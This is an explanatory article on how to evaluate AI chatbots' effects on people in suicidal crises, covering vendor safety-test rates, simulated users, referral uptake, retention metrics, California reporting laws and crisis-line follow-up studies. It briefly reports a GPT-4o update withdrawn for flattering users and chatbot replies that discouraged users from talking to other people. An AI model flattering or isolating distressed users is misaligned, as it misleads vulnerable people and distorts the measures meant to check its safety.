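The share of failing replies on this test fell substantially, from 15.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 6.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost all of the improvement came from updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI warned that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable unless they appear in the same table, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The difference between 0.934 and the 91% from October 2025 therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT improved by two percentage points.

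In September 2026, Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a broader set of safety tests that included user wellbeing. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. These results can't be ranked against OpenAI's, because each company writes its own rubric and chooses its own cases.

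Companies could make their rates better for comparing models by keeping a fixed set of conversations out of training and having the same graders score old and new models on it together. A second, random sample of real conversations would be better for estimating how often people receive a bad reply in ordinary use.

### What calmer words can mean

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he can't go on, and after several replies he writes that he feels better and is going to bed. A rater would probably record this as a de-escalation. He may be relieved, or he may be politely ending a conversation that isn't helping. He may also be hiding his thoughts because he fears the chatbot will alert somebody, or he may have given up on getting help.

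These possibilities call for different responses, but the user's words can be identical in each. If a new warning about alerts made ten in every hundred users stop mentioning suicide, raters could record ten more de-escalations per hundred users even if nobody felt better.

Morrin and colleagues argue that no one can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar things while one is settled and the other agitated. They write that in psychiatry, sometimes "our highest risk patients are the ones who say the least". But someone whose writing is disorganised and alarming may be in no danger.

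Even people who speak directly with a caller can miss suicidal thoughts. Jaycox and colleagues summarise a study at eight crisis centres in which staff had classed a group of callers as non-suicidal. At follow-up, nearly 12% of these callers said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some of those thoughts may have begun after the call, so staff did not necessarily miss suicidal thoughts in all of these callers.

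Clinicians who rate only the chatbot's reply don't have to guess how the user feels, but they can't tell what effect the reply had. A reply that follows every guideline may make no difference because the user has already closed the app or the crisis would have passed that night anyway, while a clumsy reply may prompt someone to call a friend. Clinicians' ratings are still valuable for finding replies whose text is clearly dangerous, such as those that encourage self-harm, so that companies can remove them without waiting for a follow-up study.

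### Simulated users

Researchers can also test the chatbot with a simulated user, usually another language model playing a person in distress. This avoids exposing real people to bad replies and lets researchers study conversations that would otherwise take months to collect.

Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, created 328 distressing situations and 1,152 setbacks that could interrupt a recovery. For example, a simulated user who regretted past choices might meet more successful relatives at a family gathering. After each exchange, the researchers estimated the user's emotional state, s, on a scale from negative to positive. Their simplest measure is the average over T exchanges:

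BEL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

BEL stands for baseline emotional level. A second measure scores a chatbot higher when users move up from low emotional states more often than they fall back, and a third compares their average state before and after an exchange. These measures can distinguish a chatbot that keeps a simulated user steady from one that cheers them up only until the next setback.

The method assumes that a user's next emotional state depends only on the current one. A person who has been calm for a month and a person who became calm five minutes ago would then be equally likely to stay calm, which is hard to believe of someone in a crisis. Tan and colleagues also adjust for hidden influences, such as personality, that may affect a user's emotions at two successive moments. The adjustment may improve their estimates of how one simulated state leads to another, but those estimates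 still aren't evidence about a real person's feelings.

Simulated mood can differ widely from clinical judgement. Of the nine proprietary models in Tan's comparison, a version of GPT-4o had the highest overall score in both English and Chinese. Yet OpenAI's clinicians found about twice as many undesired answers from GPT-4o as from the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. These results can both be right, because the situations were different and Tan's comparison did not include GPT-5. A simulated user's mood may also improve when a chatbot agrees with them, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

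Min and colleagues based their simulations on the chatbot histories of 22 participants, who had each donated at least six months of conversations. They combined each history with six everyday tones, six tones for discussing health and two levels of health knowledge, which made 1,584 simulated users. They ran each simulated user with three types of crisis and in three modes, for a total of 14,256 simulations.

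Each simulation had 60 sessions and ran in one of three modes. In the first, nothing unusual happened. In the second, the user had a crisis halfway through. In the third, the user also had a crisis halfway through and later brought it up again one to three times. The user might recover, stall, feel hopeful and hopeless at once, or claim to be fine while still showing signs of distress. The researchers judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's state. For instance, urging someone in acute distress to commit to long-term changes would usually count as premature.

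About 7.4% of the advice was premature in conversations about the crisis, compared with 2.3% in similar but calmer parts of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common, at 18.4%, when the user's recovery had stalled. Only an evaluation that follows the user over time could detect this, because each piece of advice might look sensible by itself.

The assistant's advice was best matched to users who said they were fine but still showed signs of distress. This offers only limited reassurance because the score covers only replies that contain advice. An assistant that believed the user and moved on without giving advice would not lose marks for timing.

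The 14,256 simulations can also give a false sense of precision, because they all came from 22 people. The researchers rightly analysed the results by person instead of treating each run as independent. More runs can show more precisely how the assistant treats variations on these users, but not how it treats kinds of people who are missing from the sample. Reviewers found that simulated messages fitted the invented users about as well as real messages did (87.9% and 88.0%). This is evidence that the simulations are realistic in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't show that real people in a crisis would behave like the simulated users.

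The assistant also could not cause a recovery in the usual sense, because each time the user returned to the crisis, the software chose a script at random, with a 50% chance of recovery whatever the assistant had said before. This is a reasonable way to test whether the assistant notices that someone is recovering, but not whether it helped them recover. Min and colleagues did not measure wellbeing or safety, and they recommend simulation mainly for studying what an AI system would do.

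In simulations where the user reacts to the chatbot, researchers can restart the same user from the same point, try a different reply and compare the results. This is impossible with a real person, and it gets round the problem Holland described. But the difference between the results depends on how the model simulating the user predicts people will react. If that model has learned that people in stories calm down after a kind speech, a chatbot that makes kind speeches will do well. Before studying real users, developers can use simulations to find replies that are badly timed, inconsistent or unsafe, and to check that a change has fixed them.

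### Linking transcripts to health records

Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to collect information about the person as well as the text. After a short conversation, researchers could ask how certain the person feels about a belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Later, they could ask how the person slept. Clinicians could also report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With the patients' consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

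This would let researchers test the rubrics by checking whether people whose conversations scored badly went on to harm themselves more often than similar people whose conversations scored well. But reports from clinicians would mostly concern people who had become ill, so researchers would also need transcripts from users who had not. Otherwise, they might blame the illness on a feature that is just as common in the conversations of people who stay well.

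Recruiting enough donors would be hard. Of the 281 people who met the criteria for Min's study, 203 reached the stage at which the researchers checked their donated chats, and the researchers used 22. Detecting a modest reduction in self-harm would take thousands of donors. People who share months of private messages and their medical records may also differ from those who refuse. People who have died cannot consent.

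Even if bad scores predicted self-harm, better-rated replies might not prevent it. Morrin and colleagues also suggest supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, such as how readily it agrees with people or how it ends a difficult conversation. If researchers assigned the settings at random and followed up with everyone, they could see whether people did better with the better-rated setting.

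## What people do next: referrals, return visits and silence

After a chat ends, a company can look at what the user does. The user may take up a referral, come back to the chatbot, or never come back. Behaviour has an advantage over ratings, because nobody has to answer a survey and few people make an appointment just to be polite. But each kind of behaviour could follow from a good outcome or a bad one:

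| Behaviour | Good outcomes that would produce it | Bad outcomes that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up a referral | Starts treatment that works; gets through the night with a counsellor | Gets so much worse that they need emergency care; goes once, has a bad experience and avoids services afterwards |
| Comes back | The chat helped and they want to build on it; they trust it enough to return in a new crisis | Their distress has not eased; the chatbot has replaced their friends or therapist |
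| Does not come back | Has recovered; now confides in a friend or therapist | Has given up on getting help; has moved to a more harmful chatbot; has died |

### From seeing a referral to using it

A referral can fail at several steps. The chatbot shows a helpline number, and the user clicks on it, contacts the service, and then attends, which means talking to someone who can help. A company can record what it showed and what the user clicked, but usually only the user and the service know whether the user made contact or attended. Clicks are also an unreliable sign of contact, since some are accidental and a person who dials the number from another phone leaves no click.

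The best evidence on later stages comes from people who called American crisis lines in 2006 and 2007. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers who had received a referral. By the interview, on average two weeks after the call, 41.9% had followed through with a referral from the counsellor. The rate was 66.7% for referrals to a mental health provider the caller already had or had used before, but only 15.8% for referrals to a new one. Gould's later figure of about 20% is closer to the rate for new providers, so a follow-through rate is hard to interpret unless we know what kind of referral it covers.

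Tracking only the recommended service would also have missed many people who got care. Among the 403 callers with a mental health referral, 51.6% used some mental health service after the call, and almost a third of them used a different service from the one the counsellor had recommended.

Callers' circumstances made a large difference to whether they used a service:

| Callers with a mental health referral | Used a mental health service after the call |
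|---|---|
| Had health insurance | 57.4% |
| Had no health insurance | 40.0% |
| Already in treatment when they called | 76.7% |
| Not in treatment when they called | 26.1% |

Suppose two crisis lines gave identical help, but 70% of the first line's callers were already in treatment, compared with 30% of the second's. At these rates, we would expect about 62% of the first line's callers to use a service afterwards and 41% of the second's. A funder might wrongly conclude that the first line had much better counsellors.

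Three-quarters of the callers who used a service were already in treatment when they called. Some of them probably already had an appointment booked and would have kept it without the call. Gould and colleagues said they did not know how far the calls had influenced people's use of services other than those the counsellors recommended. They also reached only about half of the known eligible callers, and those who agreed to an interview may have been more likely to follow advice.

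Failing to take up a referral is just as hard to interpret. The interviewers asked 141 of the people who had used no service why they hadn't. About 53% gave reasons to do with the problem itself, such as believing it would pass, they could handle it, or they no longer needed help. The researchers treated these beliefs as barriers to care, and for many callers they probably were, but some callers may have been right. About a third said they could not afford care or lacked adequate insurance, and 30.5% mentioned distrust, bad experiences or stigma. Another 43 people did not remember the referral, and 11 had contacted a service and were waiting for a call back. Those 11 would count as successes if the outcome were contact with a service, but as failures if it were attendance.

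Two weeks is also a short time to find a therapist. After a school screening programme that Gould's team had studied, only a quarter of the students who sought treatment did so within a month. Even when people do attend treatment, that doesn't show that their outcomes improved. The veterans who received caring letters used more care than earlier callers but attempted suicide about as often.

### What California will count

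California will soon publish figures on how many crisis referrals companion chatbots show to users. Showing a referral is the stage furthest from the outcome. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm, the operator must show a notification that refers them to a crisis service.

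Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027. Each report must contain:

- the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

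The office will post data from the reports online. A report filed in 2027 should cover 2026, the law's first year in force.

The number of notifications isn't the number of people who saw one, and it is even further from the number of people helped. Suppose a chatbot shows 10,000 notifications in a year to 2,500 people. If 500 of them click, 200 reach a counsellor and 120 feel safer afterwards, the report will still give the figure as 10,000. Another operator could reach the same total by showing one notification each to 10,000 people. (These numbers are invented.)

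The total could rise because the chatbot has more users, because its users are more distressed, or because the software detects more of those in distress. It could fall because fewer users are suicidal, or because they have learned to avoid the words that trigger the notification. Without more information, we can't tell whether a higher total is good or bad.

The law allows the report to contain only the listed items, so an operator that wanted to say how many different people saw a notification, or how many clicked on it, would have to publish those figures elsewhere. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but they do not have to report the measurements. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis.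 The second figure would at least have described the chatbots' own behaviour.

Crisis-line researchers have also used referrals as evidence of success. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study that assessed the American crisis line for veterans by counting its referrals, which reached 16,000 by September 2010. In another study of the same line, 84% of 646 calls had a "favorable outcome", but this included every call that ended in a referral to a local health care provider, whether or not the caller went. Responders referred 77% of higher-risk callers and 49% of lower-risk callers, so the number of referrals would probably have gone up if callers had become more suicidal.

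California's figures will still have some uses. Regulators should look closely at an operator that has millions of users but reports hardly any notifications. Changes in an operator's figures over time could also be informative if it keeps the same detector and the same rules for showing notifications, and says so publicly.

Adam's Law, a newer California law signed in September 2026, could help operators track what happens after a referral, but only for children. It leaves SB 243's reporting rule unchanged, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds duties from July 2027 for operators that allow children to use their chatbots. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator that connects the call itself could record whether the call began,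 which it can't do if it only displays a number.

These operators must also let third parties report child safety incidents to them. An operator must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has notified a parent of an imminent danger, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. (The phrase "based on" could mean that the conversations led to the harm or that they revealed it.) If the operator has not already notified a parent, it must do so if practicable. The preserved conversations could help later investigations, but these provisions do not require an operator to find out what happened to a child, even after it has notified a parent.

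### Alerting someone who can check

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets a user nominate someone whom OpenAI can alert. That person must accept the invitation within a week. When software flags a conversation as a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI sends the contact a short message only if trained reviewers also think the concern may be serious.

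According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the message tells the trusted contact that the user may have discussed suicide in a worrying way, but includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI can observe that reviewers were concerned about a conversation and that a message went to a particular person. More importantly, someone who knows the user now has a reason to find out how they are.

OpenAI does not learn what the contact finds out. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to listen, ask directly about suicide, help the person find support and agree on a time to talk again, but it does not ask them to report back. The contact might miss the message, fail to reach the user, or hear that everything is fine when it isn't. The user might also have confided in the same person that evening even without an alert.

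OpenAI could ask contacts a week later whether they had reached the user and how the user was. It says it uses the details of contacts who do not use its products only to run the feature and keep it secure, so it would probably need their agreement to use them for this. Even if many contacts did not reply, the answers would be valuable because they would come from people who had seen or spoken to the user after the crisis.

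But they would not show whether the feature worked. People who have someone they trust and are willing to name are probably safer than others even without the feature. Sophie Rottenberg had told ChatGPT not to betray her confidence, so she might never have turned it on. OpenAI could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which users to invite to set up the feature, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not. But if only 2% of those invited set it up, the average benefit across everyone invited would be a fiftieth of the benefit to those who did. Uptake could well be low, since Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, also reported that the setup may be challenging for someone in crisis.

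### When users come back

Companies routinely measure retention, which is how many users return. Retention is easy to record and affects their income, so they may be tempted to treat it as a sign that a chatbot helps.

Headspace, a meditation and mental health app, has a chatbot called Ebb. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (2026) compared two versions of it, with 393,969 users in all. The share of users who completed two sessions within seven days rose from 28.5% in the original version to 50.8% in the updated one. The share of positive ratings rose much less, from 90.4% to 93.5%.

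The update was probably a commercial success, but the study measured engagement and attitudes, not symptoms. Headspace had improved Ebb's memory of earlier chats and its safety detection, and had added new prompts and recommendations of other Headspace content. Better memory makes a chatbot more convenient to return to, even if the earlier chats didn't help. The comparison was also descriptive, so differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the increase.

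McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, studied 3,512 paying users of an app called Mental. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5, and 92.7% of sessions were followed by another session. This sounds as though nearly everyone came back, but it mostly reflects how many sessions the average user had. The users had 47,721 sessions between them, or about 14 each. Every user has exactly one last session, so the return rate must be close to:

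1 − 3,512 / 47,721 = 92.6%

An app could get the same rate if 90 of every 100 users came only once and the other ten came 127 times each. That would make 1,360 sessions, of which 1,260 would be followed by another.

More satisfied users were more likely to return, with an odds ratio of 1.34 (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.59). If that ratio applies to each extra point of satisfaction, one point would raise the chance of returning from 92.7% to about 94.4%. The link suggests that returning partly reflects whether people liked the session. But satisfaction is itself a proxy, and flattery can also satisfy people, so the link doesn't make returning a better guide to recovery. McAlister and colleagues leave the question of whether engagement leads to clinical improvement to future research.

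*Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) sorted users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, by their patterns of use. About 52% were "early dropouts", 25% used Ash weekly, 17% used it in a concentrated burst, and fewer than 6% were in the two heaviest groups. Only 298 people, or about three in every thousand, supplied depression and anxiety scores at the start and again three weeks later. Their depression scores fell by 0.51 standard deviations and their anxiety scores by 0.57.

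Heavier users appeared to improve more. The researchers found the same pattern among 23,813 users whose depression scores they predicted with a model. Predicted depression fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and by 0.13 among early dropouts.

More use may have caused more improvement, but people who were already getting better may also have found it easier to keep using Ash. People motivated to use it regularly may have been doing other helpful things too, such as exercising or seeing a therapist. The predicted scores make the sample larger but don't remove these problems. If the model had less information about people who left early, it may also have tended to predict small changes for them. Wolfe and colleagues caution against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement.

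Users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, showed the opposite pattern over a longer period. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher on any of these at the start tended to score higher a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being after adjusting for initial well-being.

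The associations were small. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. The same follow-up survey measured continued use and well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to use chatbots more. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which fits the researchers' view that chatbots displaced human company, but people may also have turned to a chatbot after losing touch with friends.

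The Ash and Character.AI studies are a good reason not to assume that a returning user is doing well. In the Character.AI study, people who used chatbots intensively at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using them a year later, which could reflect benefit, habit or a lack of alternatives. The two studies don't show that mental health chatbots help and companion chatbots harm, because the products, users and length of follow-up all differed, and neither study randomly assigned people to use a chatbot more or less.

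Companies can partly separate these explanations by experiment. Headspace could randomly assign users to the version with memory or the version without it, then ask both groups, including people who had stopped using the app, about their distress a month later. If memory doubled return visits but made no difference to distress, retention would be a poor measure of whether that feature helped.

California has decided to treat heavy use by children as a risk. By default, Adam's Law will limit children to two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots and turn off push notifications. Operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from suggesting that a child needs to return often. A fall in children's use after July 2027 might therefore mean only that the limits are working.

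### When users do not come back

Silence is the most common behaviour on some services, and how a company classifies it can determine the success rate it reports. Counting all of Ash's early dropouts as successes would put its success rate at 52% or higher, while counting them all as failures would put it at 48% or lower. The dropouts could include people who got what they needed from one conversation, even though the word "dropout" suggests failure.

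The operator of a general-purpose chatbot can use return visits to slightly reduce the number of people whose survival is in doubt. If someone mentions suicide on Sunday and asks for help with a spreadsheet on Tuesday, they were almost certainly alive on Tuesday, unless somebody else was using the account. The return visit is little evidence of how distressed they still are.

This invented example compares two services that ask returning users whether they feel better:

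| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who return and answer | 400 | 700 |
| Returning users who feel better | 240 | 385 |
| Result if non-returners count as successes | 84% | 68.5% |
| Result if non-returners count as failures | 24% | 38.5% |
| Result if non-returners count as missing | 60% | 55% |

Service A looks better if people who don't return are counted as successes or left out, and service B looks better if they are counted as failures. Counting them all as successes is the most dangerous choice, because a service could improve its result by driving people away, and a user who died would count as a success. Counting them all as failures penalises a service that helps people quickly. Leaving them out gives an accurate estimate for all users only if people who didn't return did as well, on average, as people who did.

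The true share of users who feel better is:

r × s + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the share of users who return, s is the share of returning users who feel better, and q is the share of non-returners who feel better. The share of all users who feel better is 0.24 + 0.6q for service A and 0.385 + 0.3q for service B. If q is the same for both, service A has the higher share only when more than about 48% of non-returners feel better.

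But q may well differ between the two services. Suppose most of service A's missing users left because the chatbot annoyed them, and only 30% feel better, while 80% of service B's missing users left because they had recovered. The true results would then be 42% for service A and 62.5% for service B. The services could not discover this by collecting more data on returning users, since both already know r and s exactly. To estimate q, they would have to contact some of the people who left.

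## Asking again weeks later, and the people who do not answer

In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, a study by Madelyn Gould's team, counsellors at eight American crisis centres assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the beginning and end of their calls in 2003 and 2004. Interviewers then spoke to 380 of them (35%) by telephone within about three weeks and asked how they were.

*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that callers' hopelessness and psychological pain eased during the call and continued to ease afterwards. Their intent to die also fell during the call, but no further after it. By the follow-up interview, 43.2% had had suicidal thoughts again. An earlier summary of the same data, *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005), adds that 7.4%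 had made plans and 2.9% had attempted suicide. Unlike the published paper, it reports that intent continued to fall after the call. An interviewer who asked only about hopelessness would have recorded a steady recovery. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the call.

Intent to die at the end of the call was the only measure that independently predicted later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, found a similar link with suicidal acts among callers to a Beijing hotline. Callers whose intent fell during the call had a 44% lower rate of attempts and deaths over the following year. The researchers did not adjust that figure for callers' initial intent, so it doesn't show that lowering intent prevented attempts.

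### The 2025 interviews

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed suicidal callers to 12 centres chosen to represent the American network. The calls took place between April 2020 and August 2021, and the interviews took place an average of 13 days later.

| Step | Callers remaining | Who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
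| Counsellor asked permission for a later call | 1,169 | |
| Caller agreed | 900 | 269 refused |
| Researchers selected the caller | 642 | 258 left out at random |
| Caller was eligible | 620 | 22, including 14 who said they had not been suicidal |
| Caller completed the interview | 437 | 141 not reached, 42 declined |

The interviewers therefore completed interviews with 70.5% of the eligible callers they tried to contact. The paper reports 71.3%, which does not match its counts. Leaving out 258 people at random should not bias the results, but the refusals and failed calls might.

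Counsellors never approached callers who needed the emergency services, so the study does not cover the people in the most immediate danger. It also excluded anyone who was under 18 or did not speak English. Counsellors asked for permission only on certain shifts, and the researchers acknowledge that counsellors may have been selective about whom they asked. A counsellor might well find it easier to ask a caller who sounded grateful.

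Almost everyone interviewed (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. Yet 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. These three measures also had different links with the callers' circumstances and with what happened on the call:

| | Suicidal thoughts since the call | Said it helped a lot | Said it stopped them a lot |
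|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to act on suicidal thoughts when they called | More common | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| In treatment when they called | More common | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Made a plan for staying safe after the call | No clear difference | More common | No clear difference |
| Made a plan for a future crisis | No clear difference | More common | More common |
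| Rated the counsellor's behaviour highly | Less common | More common | More common |
| Received a mental health referral | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Suicidal thoughts recurred in 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely to do so. They also recurred in 50.3% of callers in treatment and 32.6% of the rest, perhaps because people in treatment had longer-lasting problems. A crisis line with more severely ill callers would therefore probably look worse on recurrence, even if it helped each caller as much as other lines did.

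Safety plans had the opposite pattern. Of callers who had made a plan for a future crisis, 76.6% said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of those who had not. Recurrence did not clearly differ between the two groups, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile reduction. Safety plans could still prevent suicide attempts, as the brief therapy seems to have done despite having no clear effect on suicidal ideation. The study did not test this, because suicide attempts were not among its outcomes.

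### Did the call stop you?

When interviewers asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 302 callers said a lot, 81 said a little and seven said not at all. Another 44 said the question did not apply because they had not been at risk of acting on their thoughts. As with the earlier question about follow-up calls, callers had to judge what they would have done without the call. It is also hard to say what it means for a call to stop somebody "a little".

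Only callers know how close they were to acting, and some may remember the moment in the conversation when they changed their minds. They also did not all agree out of politeness, since 44 said they had not been at risk. There is some support from other fields. Jakiela reported that participants in an African experiment that included cash grants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programme affected their work.

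Other experiments give less reason to trust people's own judgement of whether they were helped. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used data from a randomised evaluation of an American job-training programme to estimate how much it had helped different kinds of participants. These estimates were unrelated to what participants said about whether the programme had helped them. Participants' answers were related to how much service they had received and how much their situation had changed since before the programme. Callers who reason in the same way will credit the call with any improvement that follows it, including the fall in distress that would have happened anyway.

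Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, extended the comparison to three programmes. They found essentially no relationship in two and a modest one in the third, where they suspect a differently worded question made the difference. McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, studied a competition whose winners received an average of $50,000 for their businesses. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped. Losers were fairly accurate about whether winning would have kept them in business, but greatly overestimated how much their firms would have grown. Nor could researchers use the owners' beliefs to identify which groups benefited most. A crisis is very different from a business grant, but imagining what would have happened without help is hardly easier after a crisis.

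There is also reason to be cautious about the crisis-line answers. In the 2025 study, 111 callers said they had been not at all likely to act on their suicidal thoughts. At least 57 of them must also have said that the call stopped them from killing themselves, even if the 111 included everyone who said it had not, said the question did not apply or left it blank. Some may have meant that the call kept them from reaching a more dangerous point later. Others may simply have been expressing gratitude.

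The wording of the question matters too. In the earlier study, interviewers asked an open question about how the call had helped, and Joiner and colleagues report that only 44 suicidal callers (11.6%) said it had prevented them from killing or harming themselves. The two figures measure different things, since someone whose life the call had saved might answer the open question by praising the counsellor's patience. But a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression of crisis lines from a reader who saw only the other.

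Taken literally, 88.1% is also far too high. The young callers in Beijing had either attempted suicide in the previous two weeks, begun an attempt around the time of the call, or planned to act within 72 hours. Of the 1,656 whom the hotline reached again, seven (about 0.4%) are known to have died by suicide during the follow-up. They had received help, so this is not the death rate without a call. But one conversation could have saved the lives of 88% of such callers only if nearly nine in ten would have died without it. The American figure is therefore good evidence that callers valued the call, but it can tell us almost nothing about how many deaths the call prevented.

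The best-known claim that a chatbot prevents suicide rests on the same kind of answer. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, a companion chatbot, for over a month. Thirty said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. 404 Media noted that Maples also runs an educational AI company. More fundamentally, the study had no control group and could not include people who had quickly given up on Replika or had died.

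The researchers did not ask everyone whether they had been suicidal or whether the chatbot had stopped them, so 3% is not the share of suicidal users whom Replika helped either. The paper's abstract and a later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, both describe the result as halted suicidal ideation. But the 30 students had described not attempting suicide, which is different from no longer thinking about it.

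Researchers can learn more from surveys that ask about harm as well as help. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and turned to AI for support. Of the 107 who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them, 65 said AI helped with this often or almost every time. Participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on AI and more harmful replies, such as ones that discouraged them from talking to other people. The survey cannot show whether AI made anyone worse, because people in greater distress may have had different conversations with it to begin with.

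In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people through a mental health organisation's website and newsletter and asked each about their most memorable use of AI in a crisis. A conversation that changed nothing is unlikely to be the most memorable one, so surveys like this are better at showing what can happen than how often it happens.

### How much the missing answers could matter

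Whether someone has had suicidal thoughts since a call is an easier question, because it is about something that happened. But researchers still learn nothing from it about people who do not answer.

In the earlier study, about 164 of the 380 people interviewed had had suicidal thoughts again. If none of the other 705 had, the recurrence rate among all 1,085 callers was 164 / 1,085, or 15%. If all of them had, it was 869 / 1,085, or 80%. These limits come from the earlier formula for users who do not return, with q, the rate among the missing people, set to 0 and then to 1:

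Lowest possible rate = r × s

Highest possible rate = r × s + (1 − r)

Here r is the share of people who answer, and s is the share of answers that report the outcome. The limits are 1 − r apart, so interviewing ten times as many callers would not bring them closer together if 65% still did not answer.

| Study | Callers sought | Answered the question | Recurrence among those who answered | Possible range |
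|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,085 | 380 | 43.2% | 15% to 80% |
| 2025 | 620 | 434 | 40.8% | 29% to 59% |

The 2025 range covers only callers who had agreed to be contacted. Including those who refused widens it to roughly 22% to 68%. The similar recurrence rates in the two studies are less reassuring than they look because the same kinds of people may have been missing from both.

Comparing two services is harder still, because the uncertainties in the two rates add together. If fewer than half of each service's users answer, the possible range for the difference includes zero, whatever the answers are. Losing equal shares of both groups does not solve the problem. *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors* compared patients with borderline personality disorder who had access to a hotline with patients who did not. After a year, the researchers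 had lost touch with 39.5% of the hotline group and 43.8% of the control group. The remaining hotline patients had made an average of 0.41 suicide attempts each, compared with 1.18 for the remaining control patients. But the patients who stayed in touch in the hotline group could have been mainly those who were doing well, while the control group could have lost patients for unrelated reasons such as moving house.

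Researchers can narrow the range if they know something about the people they missed. Kalafat and colleagues reported that the suicidal callers they followed up had been at lower risk than the others. In Beijing, too, callers the hotline could not reach were more likely to have had high suicidal intent. If the missing callers in the 2007 study did no better than those interviewed, the recurrence rate was between 43% and 80%.

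Even that range leaves out people whom counsellors never assessed. In the American study, counsellors assessed only 52.3% of eligible callers, including both suicidal callers and those in other crises. About a quarter of the rest were not assessed because they were at high risk of suicide, and about another quarter because they refused or hung up.

Repeated calls help reach more people. The Beijing hotline scheduled six follow-up calls over a year and tried each one up to three times in a day before giving up. It reached 82.8% of 2,000 high-risk callers at least once, and 16.8% of those it reached had attempted suicide or died by suicide. The rate for all 2,000 would be between 14% and 31%, depending on whether none or all of the 344 people it never reached had done so. Even 31% is too low as an upper limit, because the callers it reached were followed for less than five months on average,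 and some may have attempted suicide after their last interview.

### Estimating what the others would have said

The most common correction is weighting, which Gould's team also tried on Crisis Text Line's surveys. Suppose a service has 1,000 suicidal users, and 600 end the conversation with low intent to die and 400 with high intent. Two weeks later, 300 of the low-intent users answer a questionnaire, and 30% of them report suicidal thoughts. Only 80 of the high-intent users answer, and 70% of them report suicidal thoughts. The unweighted rate is 146 / 380, or 38%. Weighting counts each low-intent answer twice and each high-intent answer five times, which restores the original mix of users and raises the estimate to 46%.

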